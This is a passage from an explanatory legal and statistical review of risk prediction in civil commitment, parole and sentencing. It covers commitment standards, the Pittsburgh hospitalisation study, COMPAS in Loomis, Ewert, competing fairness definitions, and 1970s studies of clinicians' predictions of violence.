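A high standard of proof therefore protects people from mistakes about the size of their risk, but not from being false positives. If a state commits 100 people who each really do have a 30% chance of violence, the court has made no mistake about their risk, yet about 70 of them would have harmed nobody. Burger's division of the risk of error doesn't cover those 70. Only the first threshold, the level of risk required for commitment, can protect them, and the Supreme Court has never put a number on it.

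State legislatures and courts differ widely on what a state must prove, most visibly in the laws on sexually violent predators. These laws generally apply to offenders who are "likely" to commit another sexual offence.

| State | How likely the new offence must be | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | More probable than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| New Jersey | "Highly likely" | Clear and convincing |
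| California | A "serious and well-founded risk", which may be below 50% | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Massachusetts | Reasonably to be expected, with no fixed percentage | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Kansas | A propensity strong enough to be a "menace" to others | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

Washington's legislature defined the required level of risk in the statute, while the highest courts of California, New Jersey and Massachusetts settled their states' definitions in 2002. A man whose risk everyone agrees is 40% might qualify for commitment in California but can't in Washington, even though both states use the strictest standard of proof. Wisconsin's law once required a new offence to be "substantially probable", which the state's supreme court read as much more likely than not. Legislators later lowered the test to more likely than not, so the state could commit lower-risk men without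 having to prove its case any more convincingly.

Evaluators in these cases often use the Static-99R, an actuarial tool for sex offenders. A court can use the reoffending rate for a score to help judge whether the person meets the first threshold, if the statute specifies one. Kansas's term "menace" doesn't correspond to any rate, so jurors there have to decide how much risk is too much.

### Recent acts and repeated reviews

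Some states also require the person to have done something dangerous recently. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court in Wisconsin held that the state could not commit someone without a recent act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm. Pennsylvania's 1976 law requires that the person has inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm within the past 30 days and will probably do it again. A threat counts if he has taken some step to carry it out. The U.S. Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution requires proof of a recent dangerous act.

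An overt-act rule gives the court one ordinary factual question, whether a particular act happened, which witnesses can describe and a lawyer can contest without knowing psychiatry. It also raises the base rate of violence among the people assessed, by limiting predictions to those who have recently been violent or come close to it. The drawback is that a family may have to wait for an attack or a near miss before anyone will act. Washington applies its version to sex offenders living in the community, but generally not to those still in custody, who have had little opportunity to offend. This exception is reasonable, but it means the prediction about a man who has spent twenty years in prison may rest almost entirely on what he did before he went in.

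Periodic review is supposed to catch mistakes after commitment. The need for it follows from the rule in *O'Connor* that confinement must end when its basis does. Burger relied on such review in *Addington* when he said that a wrongful commitment could be corrected. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on it again in *Jones v. United States* (1983), which allowed automatic commitment after an insanity verdict on a lower standard of proof, partly because the defendant would get a hearing within 50 days. Kansas reviews its committed sex offenders every year. In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can hold someone for up to five days. To keep the person longer, the hospital must ask a court for up to 20 more days, and then for 90 or 180.

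A right to review protects confined people only if reviewers are willing to release them. O'Connor's staff had the power to discharge Donaldson throughout his confinement. In 2015, a federal judge found that Minnesota had never fully discharged anyone from its programme for committed sex offenders, which had run for about twenty years and held more than 700 people. The state didn't regularly reassess whether the people it held were still dangerous. The judge ruled the programme unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed his ruling.

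Reviewers also have less evidence than Burger implied. Good conduct in a locked ward can't distinguish a patient who was never going to hurt anyone from one who is dangerous only when he is drinking or living with his brother, since the second may behave well there too. Bad conduct can count against a patient, as it did against Foucha, even if the ward provoked it.

### When doctors disagree about a patient

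All of these rules assume that confinement prevents harm. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) gives reason to doubt this for borderline patients. It examines emergency commitments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The study uses the fact that emergency doctors there take the next patient on a list ranked by urgency, so chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees.

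The doctors differed widely in how often they hospitalised people. One hospitalised only 11% of the people he or she evaluated, while 46 of the 424 doctors hospitalised everyone. The researchers examined 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They compared patients who arrived at the same hospital on similar shifts but happened to see doctors who hospitalised people at different rates. Any difference in what happened to those patients afterwards should come from the extra hospitalisations. The method can measure effects only on people whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others released, about 43% of the total. It can't show what hospitalisation did for patients whom every doctor would have kept.

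Hospitalisation raised the borderline group's estimated risk of facing a violent criminal charge within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. It also raised their risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from 1.1%, give or take 0.8.

Lost work and housing may explain part of this. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, and more people with no recent history of homelessness used shelters. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that a hospital stay led to more outpatient care. Nearly two-thirds of those hospitalised stayed five days or less, so the hospital could physically prevent violence for only a small part of the three months.

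In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts both that patients reached doctors at random and that doctors affected outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise. There is fairly good evidence against the first doubt, since patients' recorded characteristics helped predict who was hospitalised but not who saw a strict doctor, although unrecorded differences could remain. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test the second assumption, but a separate team treats patients after they leave the emergency department, which makes it more plausible.

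The estimated increase in violent charges held up under all the main checks on the method, but the increase in deaths was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in some alternative versions of the analysis. Among patients who stayed five days or fewer, the rise in violent charges was smaller and could have been due to chance. The county also hospitalised 78% of the people in the sample, a high rate that may be partly due to a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Borderline patients in a county that hospitalised fewer people would be sicker on average, and might benefit from hospitalisation.

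If the estimates are right, releasing these patients was on average safer for everyone, so the usual trade-off between public safety and liberty disappears for this group. The formula for dividing the risk of error assumes that wrongful release does harm that must be weighed against the harm of wrongful confinement. The 3.3% figure is also sobering, because Pennsylvania's test is a "clear and present danger". Doctors were assessing suicide risk and self-neglect as well as violence, and charges miss some violent acts, but most of these patients plainly weren't about to attack anyone.

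### Pressure to commit more people

Governments have been making commitment easier. In July 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to seek the reversal of court rulings that impede the commitment of mentally ill people who pose a risk to others, or who live on the streets and can't care for themselves. The order supports wider use of commitment, but it can't change *Addington* or *O'Connor*, and states run nearly all commitments.

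New York widened its commitment law in 2025 to cover people whose illness leaves them unable to meet basic needs such as food, shelter or medical care. California made a similar change in a 2023 law, which also added severe addiction as a ground and let counties delay implementation until January 2026. Emanuel and colleagues also list Maryland, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington, D.C., among the places that have expanded involuntary treatment or are considering it.

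The New York and California changes depend less on predicting violence than on judging whether people can look after themselves, which a doctor can observe more directly. They will still bring in more borderline patients, the group that did worse in Pittsburgh. Welle, who works for the county, told MindSite News in *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) that abolishing emergency commitment because of the study would be "a tragic conclusion", and he thought the county should instead "dial back" the cases in the grey area.

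## How did risk scores enter parole and sentencing, and how did courts treat them?

Parole boards began using statistical scores in the 1930s, and by the 2010s several American states required judges to see one before sentencing. U.S. courts have mostly allowed both uses. They have asked parole boards to hold a hearing and give a reason, and sentencing judges to read some warnings, but they have rarely asked anyone to show that a score is accurate. Canada's highest court did expect the country's prison service to check whether its scores were accurate, in a dispute that one prisoner had pursued for eighteen years.

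### From parole tables to COMPAS

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He compared the men who violated parole with those who didn't, using 21 factors that included the offence, work record and "social type", such as "hobo", "ne'er-do-well" or "farm boy". A man earned one point for each factor that placed him in a group with a lower than average violation rate. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of men with two to four points.

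Those rates make the method look more accurate than it was, because Burgess calculated them from the same records he had used to choose the factors. A scale nearly always predicts less accurately for new people. Illinois nevertheless began giving its parole board predictions of this kind in 1933.

The federal parole board, later renamed the U.S. Parole Commission, went further in the 1970s by tying how long a prisoner served to a score. In the 1981 version, its Salient Factor Score ran from 0 to 10, and higher scores meant lower predicted risk. The last column of the table shows the scoring for an invented prisoner, a 22-year-old robber with two earlier convictions and one earlier prison term, who committed the robbery a year after his release while still on parole.

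| Factor | Points available | Invented prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | 3 for none, 2 for one, 1 for two or three | 1 |
| Earlier terms in custody of more than 30 days | 2 for none, 1 for one or two | 1 |
| Age at the time of the offence | 2 if 26 or over, 1 if 20 to 25 | 1 |
| At least three years free since any earlier term | 1 | 0 |
| Not on probation, on parole, in custody or on the run at the time | 1 | 0 |
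| No history of heroin dependence | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 |

The commission then looked up the total in a grid, with columns for four risk groups based on score and rows for eight levels of crime seriousness. Robbery was at level five, where the recommended time in prison was 24 to 36 months for a "very good" risk (8 to 10 points), 36 to 48 for a "good" one, 48 to 60 for a "fair" one and 60 to 72 for a "poor" one. The invented prisoner's four points made him a fair risk, so he could expect to serve four to five years. A robber of the same age with no record would score 9 and could expect to serve two to three years. The commission could depart from the range if it gave reasons.

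Follow-up studies could show that prisoners with four points failed on parole more often than prisoners with nine, but not that the first group should therefore serve two more years. The commission made that choice when it filled in the grid. Congress later abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards, although the commission kept its older cases.

Modern tools generally estimate only the reoffending rate and leave a judge or board to decide what to do about it. Slobogin describes the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool as state of the art. In its first validation study, 60% of the people it rated high risk committed a violent offence within two years, compared with 30% of the medium group and under 10% of the low group. The tool uses more information about a person's circumstances than Burgess did, including disposable income and neighbourhood rates of divorce and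 welfare receipt.

Most tools still add up points for a short list of facts, much as Burgess's did, though the facts now carry different weights. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail instrument discussed in Section 1, adds up nine factors. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS, a commercial tool that many courts and prisons use, suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They think the gains from machine learning may be small because the inputs are so simple: age, criminal record, pending charges, and employment.

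### How closely courts check a parole board

The U.S. Constitution gives little protection to a prisoner who thinks a parole board has misjudged him. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a convicted person has no constitutional right to release before the end of his sentence. Nebraska's statute required the board to release an eligible prisoner unless one of several listed reasons applied, and the Court agreed that this wording gave prisoners an expectation of release that deserved some protection. But it held that the board only had to give the prisoner an informal hearing and, if it refused parole, tell him why. The board didn't have to identify the evidence it relied on.

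Chief Justice Burger wrote *Greenholtz* only a month after he had required clear and convincing evidence for commitment in *Addington*. He distinguished taking away liberty that a person has from declining to restore liberty lost through a conviction. He also thought parole decisions depended partly on "purely subjective appraisals" by experienced board members. That is a reason for judges to defer to the board, but it is just as much a reason to doubt the board's judgment. The same distinction appears in how often the state must review its decision. Kansas's committed sex offenders get a yearly review, but in *Garner v. Jones* (2000), as Slobogin notes, the Court upheld an eight-year wait between parole reviews.

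In *In re Lawrence* (2008), California's highest court required more than a cruel crime to justify denying parole. Sandra Lawrence had killed her lover's wife in 1971. The parole board found her suitable for release four times, and a governor reversed the decision each time. In 2005, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger based his reversal on the cruelty of the murder. State law required only "some evidence" for such a decision, which is about the lowest standard possible, and any brutal murder would meet it if brutality alone were enough.

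In *Lawrence*, the court held by four votes to three that the evidence must show that the prisoner is dangerous now. A governor or board citing an old crime therefore had to connect it to a present danger. The facts of a crime never change, so if they were enough on their own, a governor could cite them every year until the prisoner died, whatever she had done since.

This requirement was modest, as the same court showed that day in *In re Shaputis* (2008). It upheld the refusal to release a man who had killed his wife, largely because he lacked insight into what he had done. Insight is at least a fact about the present, but whether a prisoner has it is a matter of opinion, often a psychologist's, and is much harder for him to disprove than a claim about his disciplinary record.

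Federal judges had meanwhile begun to enforce California's "some evidence" rule as a constitutional right. The U.S. Supreme Court stopped them, without dissent, in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011). The two prisoners in that case had been able to speak at their hearings, see their records in advance and learn why parole was denied, and the Court held that federal courts could inquire no further. Whether the evidence justified the prediction was a question of state law, so a prisoner in a state without a rule like California's may have nowhere to raise that question.

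### When the prisoner must prove that he is safe

From April 2005, courts in England and Wales could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP), a sentence that made release depend almost entirely on prediction. It was for people who had committed certain violent or sexual offences and seemed likely to cause serious harm by committing more. The judge set a minimum term as punishment, in some cases less than two years. After that, the prisoner was held with no maximum term until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. In the early years, judges had to presume that an offender with an earlier conviction for such an offence was dangerous, unless that would be unreasonable.

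The government had expected the IPP sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population. Courts imposed it 8,711 times before Parliament abolished it in 2012, and abolition didn't apply to people already serving it. At the end of 2024, about 2,600 of them were still in prison. Around 1,000 had never been released, twelve years after abolition. The rest had been released and then recalled, which can happen for breaking a licence condition, without a new conviction.

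The burden of proof explains much of this. Suppose the best possible estimate of a prisoner's risk is a 20% chance of a serious offence. Washington State couldn't commit him under its sexual predator law, because it would have to show that he will probably offend again. The Parole Board could keep him in prison on the same evidence, because it could reasonably say that it isn't satisfied he is safe.

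Prisoners usually tried to meet the test by taking courses meant to reduce their risk. Many prisons didn't have enough places, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had detained three IPP prisoners arbitrarily while they waited for courses they needed. Taking a course also wasn't always good evidence of lower risk. A Ministry of Justice evaluation in 2017 found that 10% of men who took the main prison programme for sex offenders committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of similar men who didn't take it. The ministry had by then withdrawn the programme, which for years had been a standard way for prisoners to show they had become safer.

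### The score Eric Loomis couldn't inspect

American judges have also used risk scores when sentencing defendants. The leading case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

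The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rate a defendant from one to ten on three kinds of risk: misconduct before trial, any reoffending, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

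Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. The score described a group and not him as an individual. And it took account of his sex.

All seven justices rejected these arguments. On secrecy, they said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the statement that he had been arrested 12 times, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This answers only part of the objection, because a defendant can correct the number of arrests but can't argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight if he doesn't know the weight. Loomis's expert testified that the judge didn't know which state's population the tool had compared Loomis with. Rules such as *Daubert*, which would have required a closer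 look at the science, don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin.

The justices didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about it and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but her colleagues refused it without explanation. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) suggests that courts could get around the trade secret problem by letting the defence examine the formula under a protective order that forbids sharing it. The paper also suggests preserving a copy of the algorithm and its data each time it produces a score, since a system that keeps learning may give a different score by the time of an appeal.

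On the second argument, the court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if he had never been violent. The court thought judges could handle this limitation if the score was one consideration among several. On the third argument, it held that because men reoffend more often than women, a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The following year, in *Buck*, Chief Justice Roberts rejected the equivalent argument about race. Loomis hadn't claimed unequal treatment under the equal protection clause, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether accuracy was a sufficient defense to such a claim.

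The court then set conditions. Any sentencing report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the score;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
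- COMPAS was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the conditions of supervision in the community. The score may also be a factor, but not the deciding one, in whether an offender can be supervised there safely. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

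These rules are difficult to apply together. For many defendants, deciding whether they can live safely in the community also decides whether they go to prison. Loomis's judge mentioned the score in the same sentence in which he ruled out probation. The court upheld the prison sentence because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without the score, and it concluded that he had given COMPAS "little or no weight". Any judge could say this, and an appeal court would have trouble disproving it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that raises the same difficulty.

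The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge learns from them that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for the defendant being sentenced. A judge who takes them seriously could reasonably either ignore the score or discount it slightly. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

### Tools nobody had checked on Indigenous prisoners

The lack of a local study led to a warning label in Wisconsin, but a similar gap led to a different legal result in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, was serving life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. Canada's prison service had assessed him with tools including a psychopathy checklist and the VRAG, the twelve-factor violence instrument described in Section 1. Researchers had developed these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert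 first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but it never did.

The scores had affected his security level, his requests for escorted leave and the service's advice on parole. The trial judge in the Federal Court's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) said that a score sticks with an offender "like a branding", a remark quoted in a later Canadian judgment.

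Nobody could say whether the tools' scores for Ewert were wrong. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought cultural differences probably affected the scores to some degree, but couldn't say whether the effect was tolerably small or serious. The government's expert thought the tools worked. An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

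The Supreme Court of Canada decided, by seven votes to two, that he didn't have to. A statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about offenders was as accurate as possible. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and could have researched it, but it hadn't done so for the five tools in dispute. It had studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. To keep using the five, it would at least have to investigate whether they worked differently for Indigenous people.

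The government had argued that actuarial tools were valuable because they were objective and less prone to bias than clinical judgment. Justice Richard Wagner replied that the service should check these tools precisely because their claimed advantage is that scientists can validate them. He added that a culturally biased tool might underestimate risk and so endanger the public. The two dissenters thought the statute required only accurate records, such as correctly entered test scores.

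Ewert's victory was narrow. The Court declared that the service had broken the statute but overturned no decision about him. He lost his constitutional claims because uncertainty about a tool's accuracy doesn't prove that using it is arbitrary, and he hadn't shown that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Still, *Ewert*, unlike *Loomis*, lets prisoners require the state to check a tool's accuracy when they can't prove that the tool is wrong, often because only the state has the data. American courts applying the general guarantee of due process had no comparable statute, so the difference comes as much from Canada's legislators as from its judges.

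### Two definitions of a fair score

The kind of research the Canadian court wanted may not settle whether a tool is fair. In May 2016, seven weeks before the *Loomis* decision, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica compared the scores with whether defendants were arrested again within two years. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. COMPAS therefore overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants.

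Northpointe replied that ProPublica had measured the wrong thing. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A judge could therefore draw roughly the same conclusion from such a rating whatever the defendant's race.

Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same records, but the two sides disagreed about which fraction should be equal across the two racial groups. In Broward County, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. When base rates differ like this, a tool generally can't satisfy both sides. A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated tool can illustrate why. In each of two groups, 60% of the people it rates high risk and 20% of those it rates low risk reoffend.

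| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| People rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Harmless people rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

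In both groups, 40% of the people rated high risk do not reoffend. But a person who does not reoffend is more than four times as likely to be rated high risk in Group A as in Group B. More people in Group A reoffend, so the tool has to rate more of them as high risk, which also produces more mistaken high ratings.

Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value from Section 1 gives the general rule. Here *v* is that value, *b* is again the base rate, and *s* and *f* are the shares of reoffenders and of harmless people whom the tool flags:

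$$f = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times s$$

If *v* and *s* are the same in two groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the tool makes no false alarms. Broward County's base rates alone would make *f* about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the base rates don't account for the whole gap.

A designer could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose the tool flagged 60% of reoffenders and 30% of harmless people in both groups. A flagged person would then have a 67% chance of reoffending in Group A but only 46% in Group B, and a judge who treated all flagged people alike would be too harsh on Group B. The researchers Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no tool can avoid this kind of conflict, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

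Someone therefore has to choose between the two measures. Northpointe's suits an official who wants to know what a score means, while ProPublica's suits a harmless defendant who wants to know how likely he is to be treated as dangerous. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin mentioned ProPublica's finding and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but it chose neither measure and left judges with the warning about minority offenders.

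The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a tool calibrated to arrests will reproduce it. Mayson wrote in a 2019 article, quoted by Villasenor and Foggo, that "any method of prediction will project the inequalities of the past into the future". Abandoning scores wouldn't solve this, since judges and parole boards look at arrest records too.

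## How often were clinicians' predictions wrong?

In five studies published in the 1970s, researchers traced people whom clinicians had judged dangerous. In each study, most of these people (54% to 86%) had no violence on record afterwards. Those figures probably overstate how often the clinicians were wrong, because hospitals prevent some violence and the police never hear about some of the rest. But in one of the studies, the people judged dangerous were no more violent than the people judged safe, and gaps in the records can't easily explain that.

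### Patients released by court order

A prediction that leads to confinement is hard to check, because the confined person has little chance to show whether it was right. The U.S. Supreme Court unintentionally created a test of such predictions in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The Court held that this denied him equal protection, and the state had to move nearly 1,000 patients like him to ordinary mental hospitals.

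The ordinary hospitals that received the patients expected them to be dangerous. Monahan's *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* describes how these hospitals set up secure wards and trained their staff in judo, precautions that proved largely unnecessary. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed 967 of the patients, who had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that 20% of them assaulted someone in the next four and a half years, including assaults that caused no injury but excluding self-defence. Only 24 patients returned to a secure hospital. In a smaller group of 121 whom the ordinary hospitals later discharged, nine were convicted of a crime over an average of two and a half years, and only one of the crimes was violent.

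A similar ruling in Pennsylvania, *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), led to the release of another group of patients. According to Monahan, Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 438 of them for four years and found that 14% had injured someone or tried to.

These two studies are especially valuable because the courts released whole classes of patients, not just those who had persuaded a judge or doctor that they were safe. But the "predictions" were mostly implied. A hospital that still held a man after 14 years had in effect judged him too dangerous to move, although in some cases it may not have reconsidered him. Neither study compared the released patients with similar patients whom doctors considered safe, so neither can show whether the doctors had picked out the more violent people.

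Steadman and Cocozza looked for facts that would have identified the violent patients and found two: being under 50 and having a more serious criminal record. In a sample of 98 patients released into the community, 36 had both, and 11 of those 36 were later violent, compared with three of the other 62. Yet someone who predicted violence by all 36 would have made 28 mistakes (25 false alarms and three misses), while someone who predicted that nobody would be violent would have made 14. The researchers concluded that predicting no violence at all was statistically the best strategy. That conclusion treats a missed assault as no worse than a false alarm, which few hospital directors would accept.

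### Studies with a comparison group

Three other studies followed people judged safe as well as people judged dangerous.

| Group | Number judged dangerous | Follow-up | What counted | Rate among those judged dangerous | Rate among those judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients, New York | 967 | 4½ years | Any assault, in hospital or outside | 20% | No such group |
| Dixon patients, Pennsylvania | 438 | 4 years | Injuring someone or trying to | 14% | No such group |
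| Offenders at Bridgewater, Massachusetts | 49 | 5 years | Serious assault | 35% | 8% |
| Patients at Patuxent, Maryland | 221 | 3 years | Any new offence | 46% | 7% |
| Defendants unfit for trial, New York | 96 | 3 years | Arrest for a violent crime | 14% | 16% |

Defenders of clinical prediction usually cite the Bridgewater study, by Harry Kozol and colleagues. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each of almost 600 offenders, most of whom had committed sex crimes. The courts released 49 men whom the team considered dangerous, and those men were more than four times as likely to commit a serious assault as the 386 whom the team considered safe. Kozol concluded that dangerousness "can reliably be diagnosed".

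Steadman objected that the two groups hadn't been free for the same length of time. The team had treated 82 of the 386 "safe" men before releasing them, which left them only 5 to 11 months in the community during the follow-up. Eighteen of the 49 "dangerous" men had also been treated, but were free for 18 to 24 months. The published figures don't give the time free for anyone else. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in opportunity to reoffend. On the other hand, the judges presumably refused to release the men who looked worst, so the 49 were probably milder than the team's full list of dangerous offenders, which would make the gap too small. The published data don't show which effect was larger.

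The figures from Patuxent, a similar institution, look even better for the clinicians, but they count any new offence, violent or not. The patients whom the staff recommended for release also received outpatient treatment on parole, which may have kept some of them from reoffending. Among the patients whom the court released against the staff's advice, 46% of those released directly from the hospital reoffended, compared with 39% of those who first had a trial period of conditional release.

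Cocozza and Steadman ran the cleanest test, and the psychiatrists failed it. The study followed defendants whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial in 1971 and 1972. Two psychiatrists examined each defendant and stated whether he was dangerous, so the prediction was explicit, and the researchers tracked those judged dangerous and those judged safe in the same way. Of the defendants who later returned to the community, 13 of the 96 judged dangerous (14%) were arrested for a violent crime, as were 11 of the 70 judged safe (16%). The groups didn't differ significantly on any other measure either, including assaults in hospital and readmission for violence. With so few people, the margin of error on the difference in arrest rates is about 11 percentage points either way, so the psychiatrists might have had a modest predictive ability that the study couldn't detect, but they plainly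 didn't have a large one.

### Where "wrong two times out of three" came from

The estimate that both sides argued over in *Barefoot* comes from Monahan's review of this research in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981). He concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were "accurate in no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". In the same sentence, he limited the claim to predictions over several years about people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness. It didn't cover a doctor deciding whether to keep a patient overnight, or a defendant with no diagnosis. Monahan also thought prediction was sometimes "empirically possible and ethically appropriate", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote.

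The estimate is the share of false positives among the people judged dangerous, or one minus the positive predictive value. It is easy to misread as an overall error rate, but the Bridgewater figures show how different the two can be.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged dangerous | 17 | 32 | 49 |
| Judged safe | 31 | 355 | 386 |
| Total | 48 | 387 | 435 |

The team was wrong about 32 of the 49 men it judged dangerous (65%), but it was wrong about only 63 of all 435 men (14%), and it judged only 8% of the harmless men dangerous. Its record was still not good, because it missed 31 of the 48 men who committed serious assaults. If it had called all 435 men safe, it would have been wrong about only 11% of them.

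Mossman (2000) argues in *Assessing the Risk of Violence* that the one-in-three figure made clinicians look worse than they were, because of the base-rate effect described in Section 1. He points out that an airport metal detector would look inaccurate by the same measure, since nearly all of its alarms are false.

Mossman preferred the AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The clinicians in these studies had given only yes-or-no answers, so he had to assume how they would have done with a stricter or looser cut-off. He estimated an AUC of 0.76 for Bridgewater and 0.48 for the New York defendants, which is slightly worse than chance. For Patuxent he got 0.82 from the institution's own figures but only 0.58 from a later analysis by Steadman. The average of the four was 0.67, so the clinicians would rank a violent person above a harmless one about two times in three. By coincidence, the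 same research can therefore support claims that clinicians are wrong two times in three and that they are right two times in three. But the four results disagree so much that their average is weak evidence, and Mossman's own margin of error runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.80.

Even if Mossman is right that clinicians beat chance, that may not be the right test. A psychiatrist named McGarry had responded to criticism of such predictions by asking, "Who could do it any better?" Steadman thought this was the wrong question. The statutes allow the state to lock someone up if he is dangerous, so a prediction has to be accurate enough to satisfy the statute, not just better than other poor predictions. Steadman's argument is persuasive where the law specifies a level of risk, but the law often doesn't, as Section 3 explained.

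### Clinicians in the emergency room

The best evidence that clinicians have some ability to predict violence comes from a later study in a psychiatric emergency department, *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993). The researchers matched 357 patients whom clinicians expected to be violent with other patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status. For six months, they interviewed the patients and someone who knew each of them well, and checked official records. They counted as violent any incident in which the patient laid hands on another person or threatened somebody with a weapon.

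By this measure, 53% of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent were violent, compared with 36% of the matched patients. Young men are more violent than old women, so a clinician could beat chance using only age and sex. The matching removed that advantage, so the gap of 17 percentage points measures what clinicians added from everything else they had noticed. For women, their predictions were not detectably better than chance.

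Violence was far more common in this study than in those from the 1970s, partly because the definition included shoves and partly because the researchers asked about it. So although clinicians were now right about 53% of the people they flagged, up from a third, this doesn't show that they had improved. The Bridgewater team was right about a smaller share of the people it flagged, but those people were four times as likely to be violent as the rest, compared with one and a half times in this study.

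Many writers expected short-term predictions to be much better than long-term ones. Miller and Morris thought that predictions made in a crisis had "much higher levels of reliability", and Justice Blackmun made a similar point in *Barefoot*. This expectation is reasonable, because to predict what a person will do over several years, a clinician has to predict his circumstances as well as his reaction to them. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* mentions a study of 327 men released from Massachusetts prisons, in which 65% of those who found a satisfactory job in the first three months completed parole, compared with 36% of those who didn't. Finding a job may not have caused the men to complete parole, but a psychiatrist examining a man in his cell would not have known whether he would find one.

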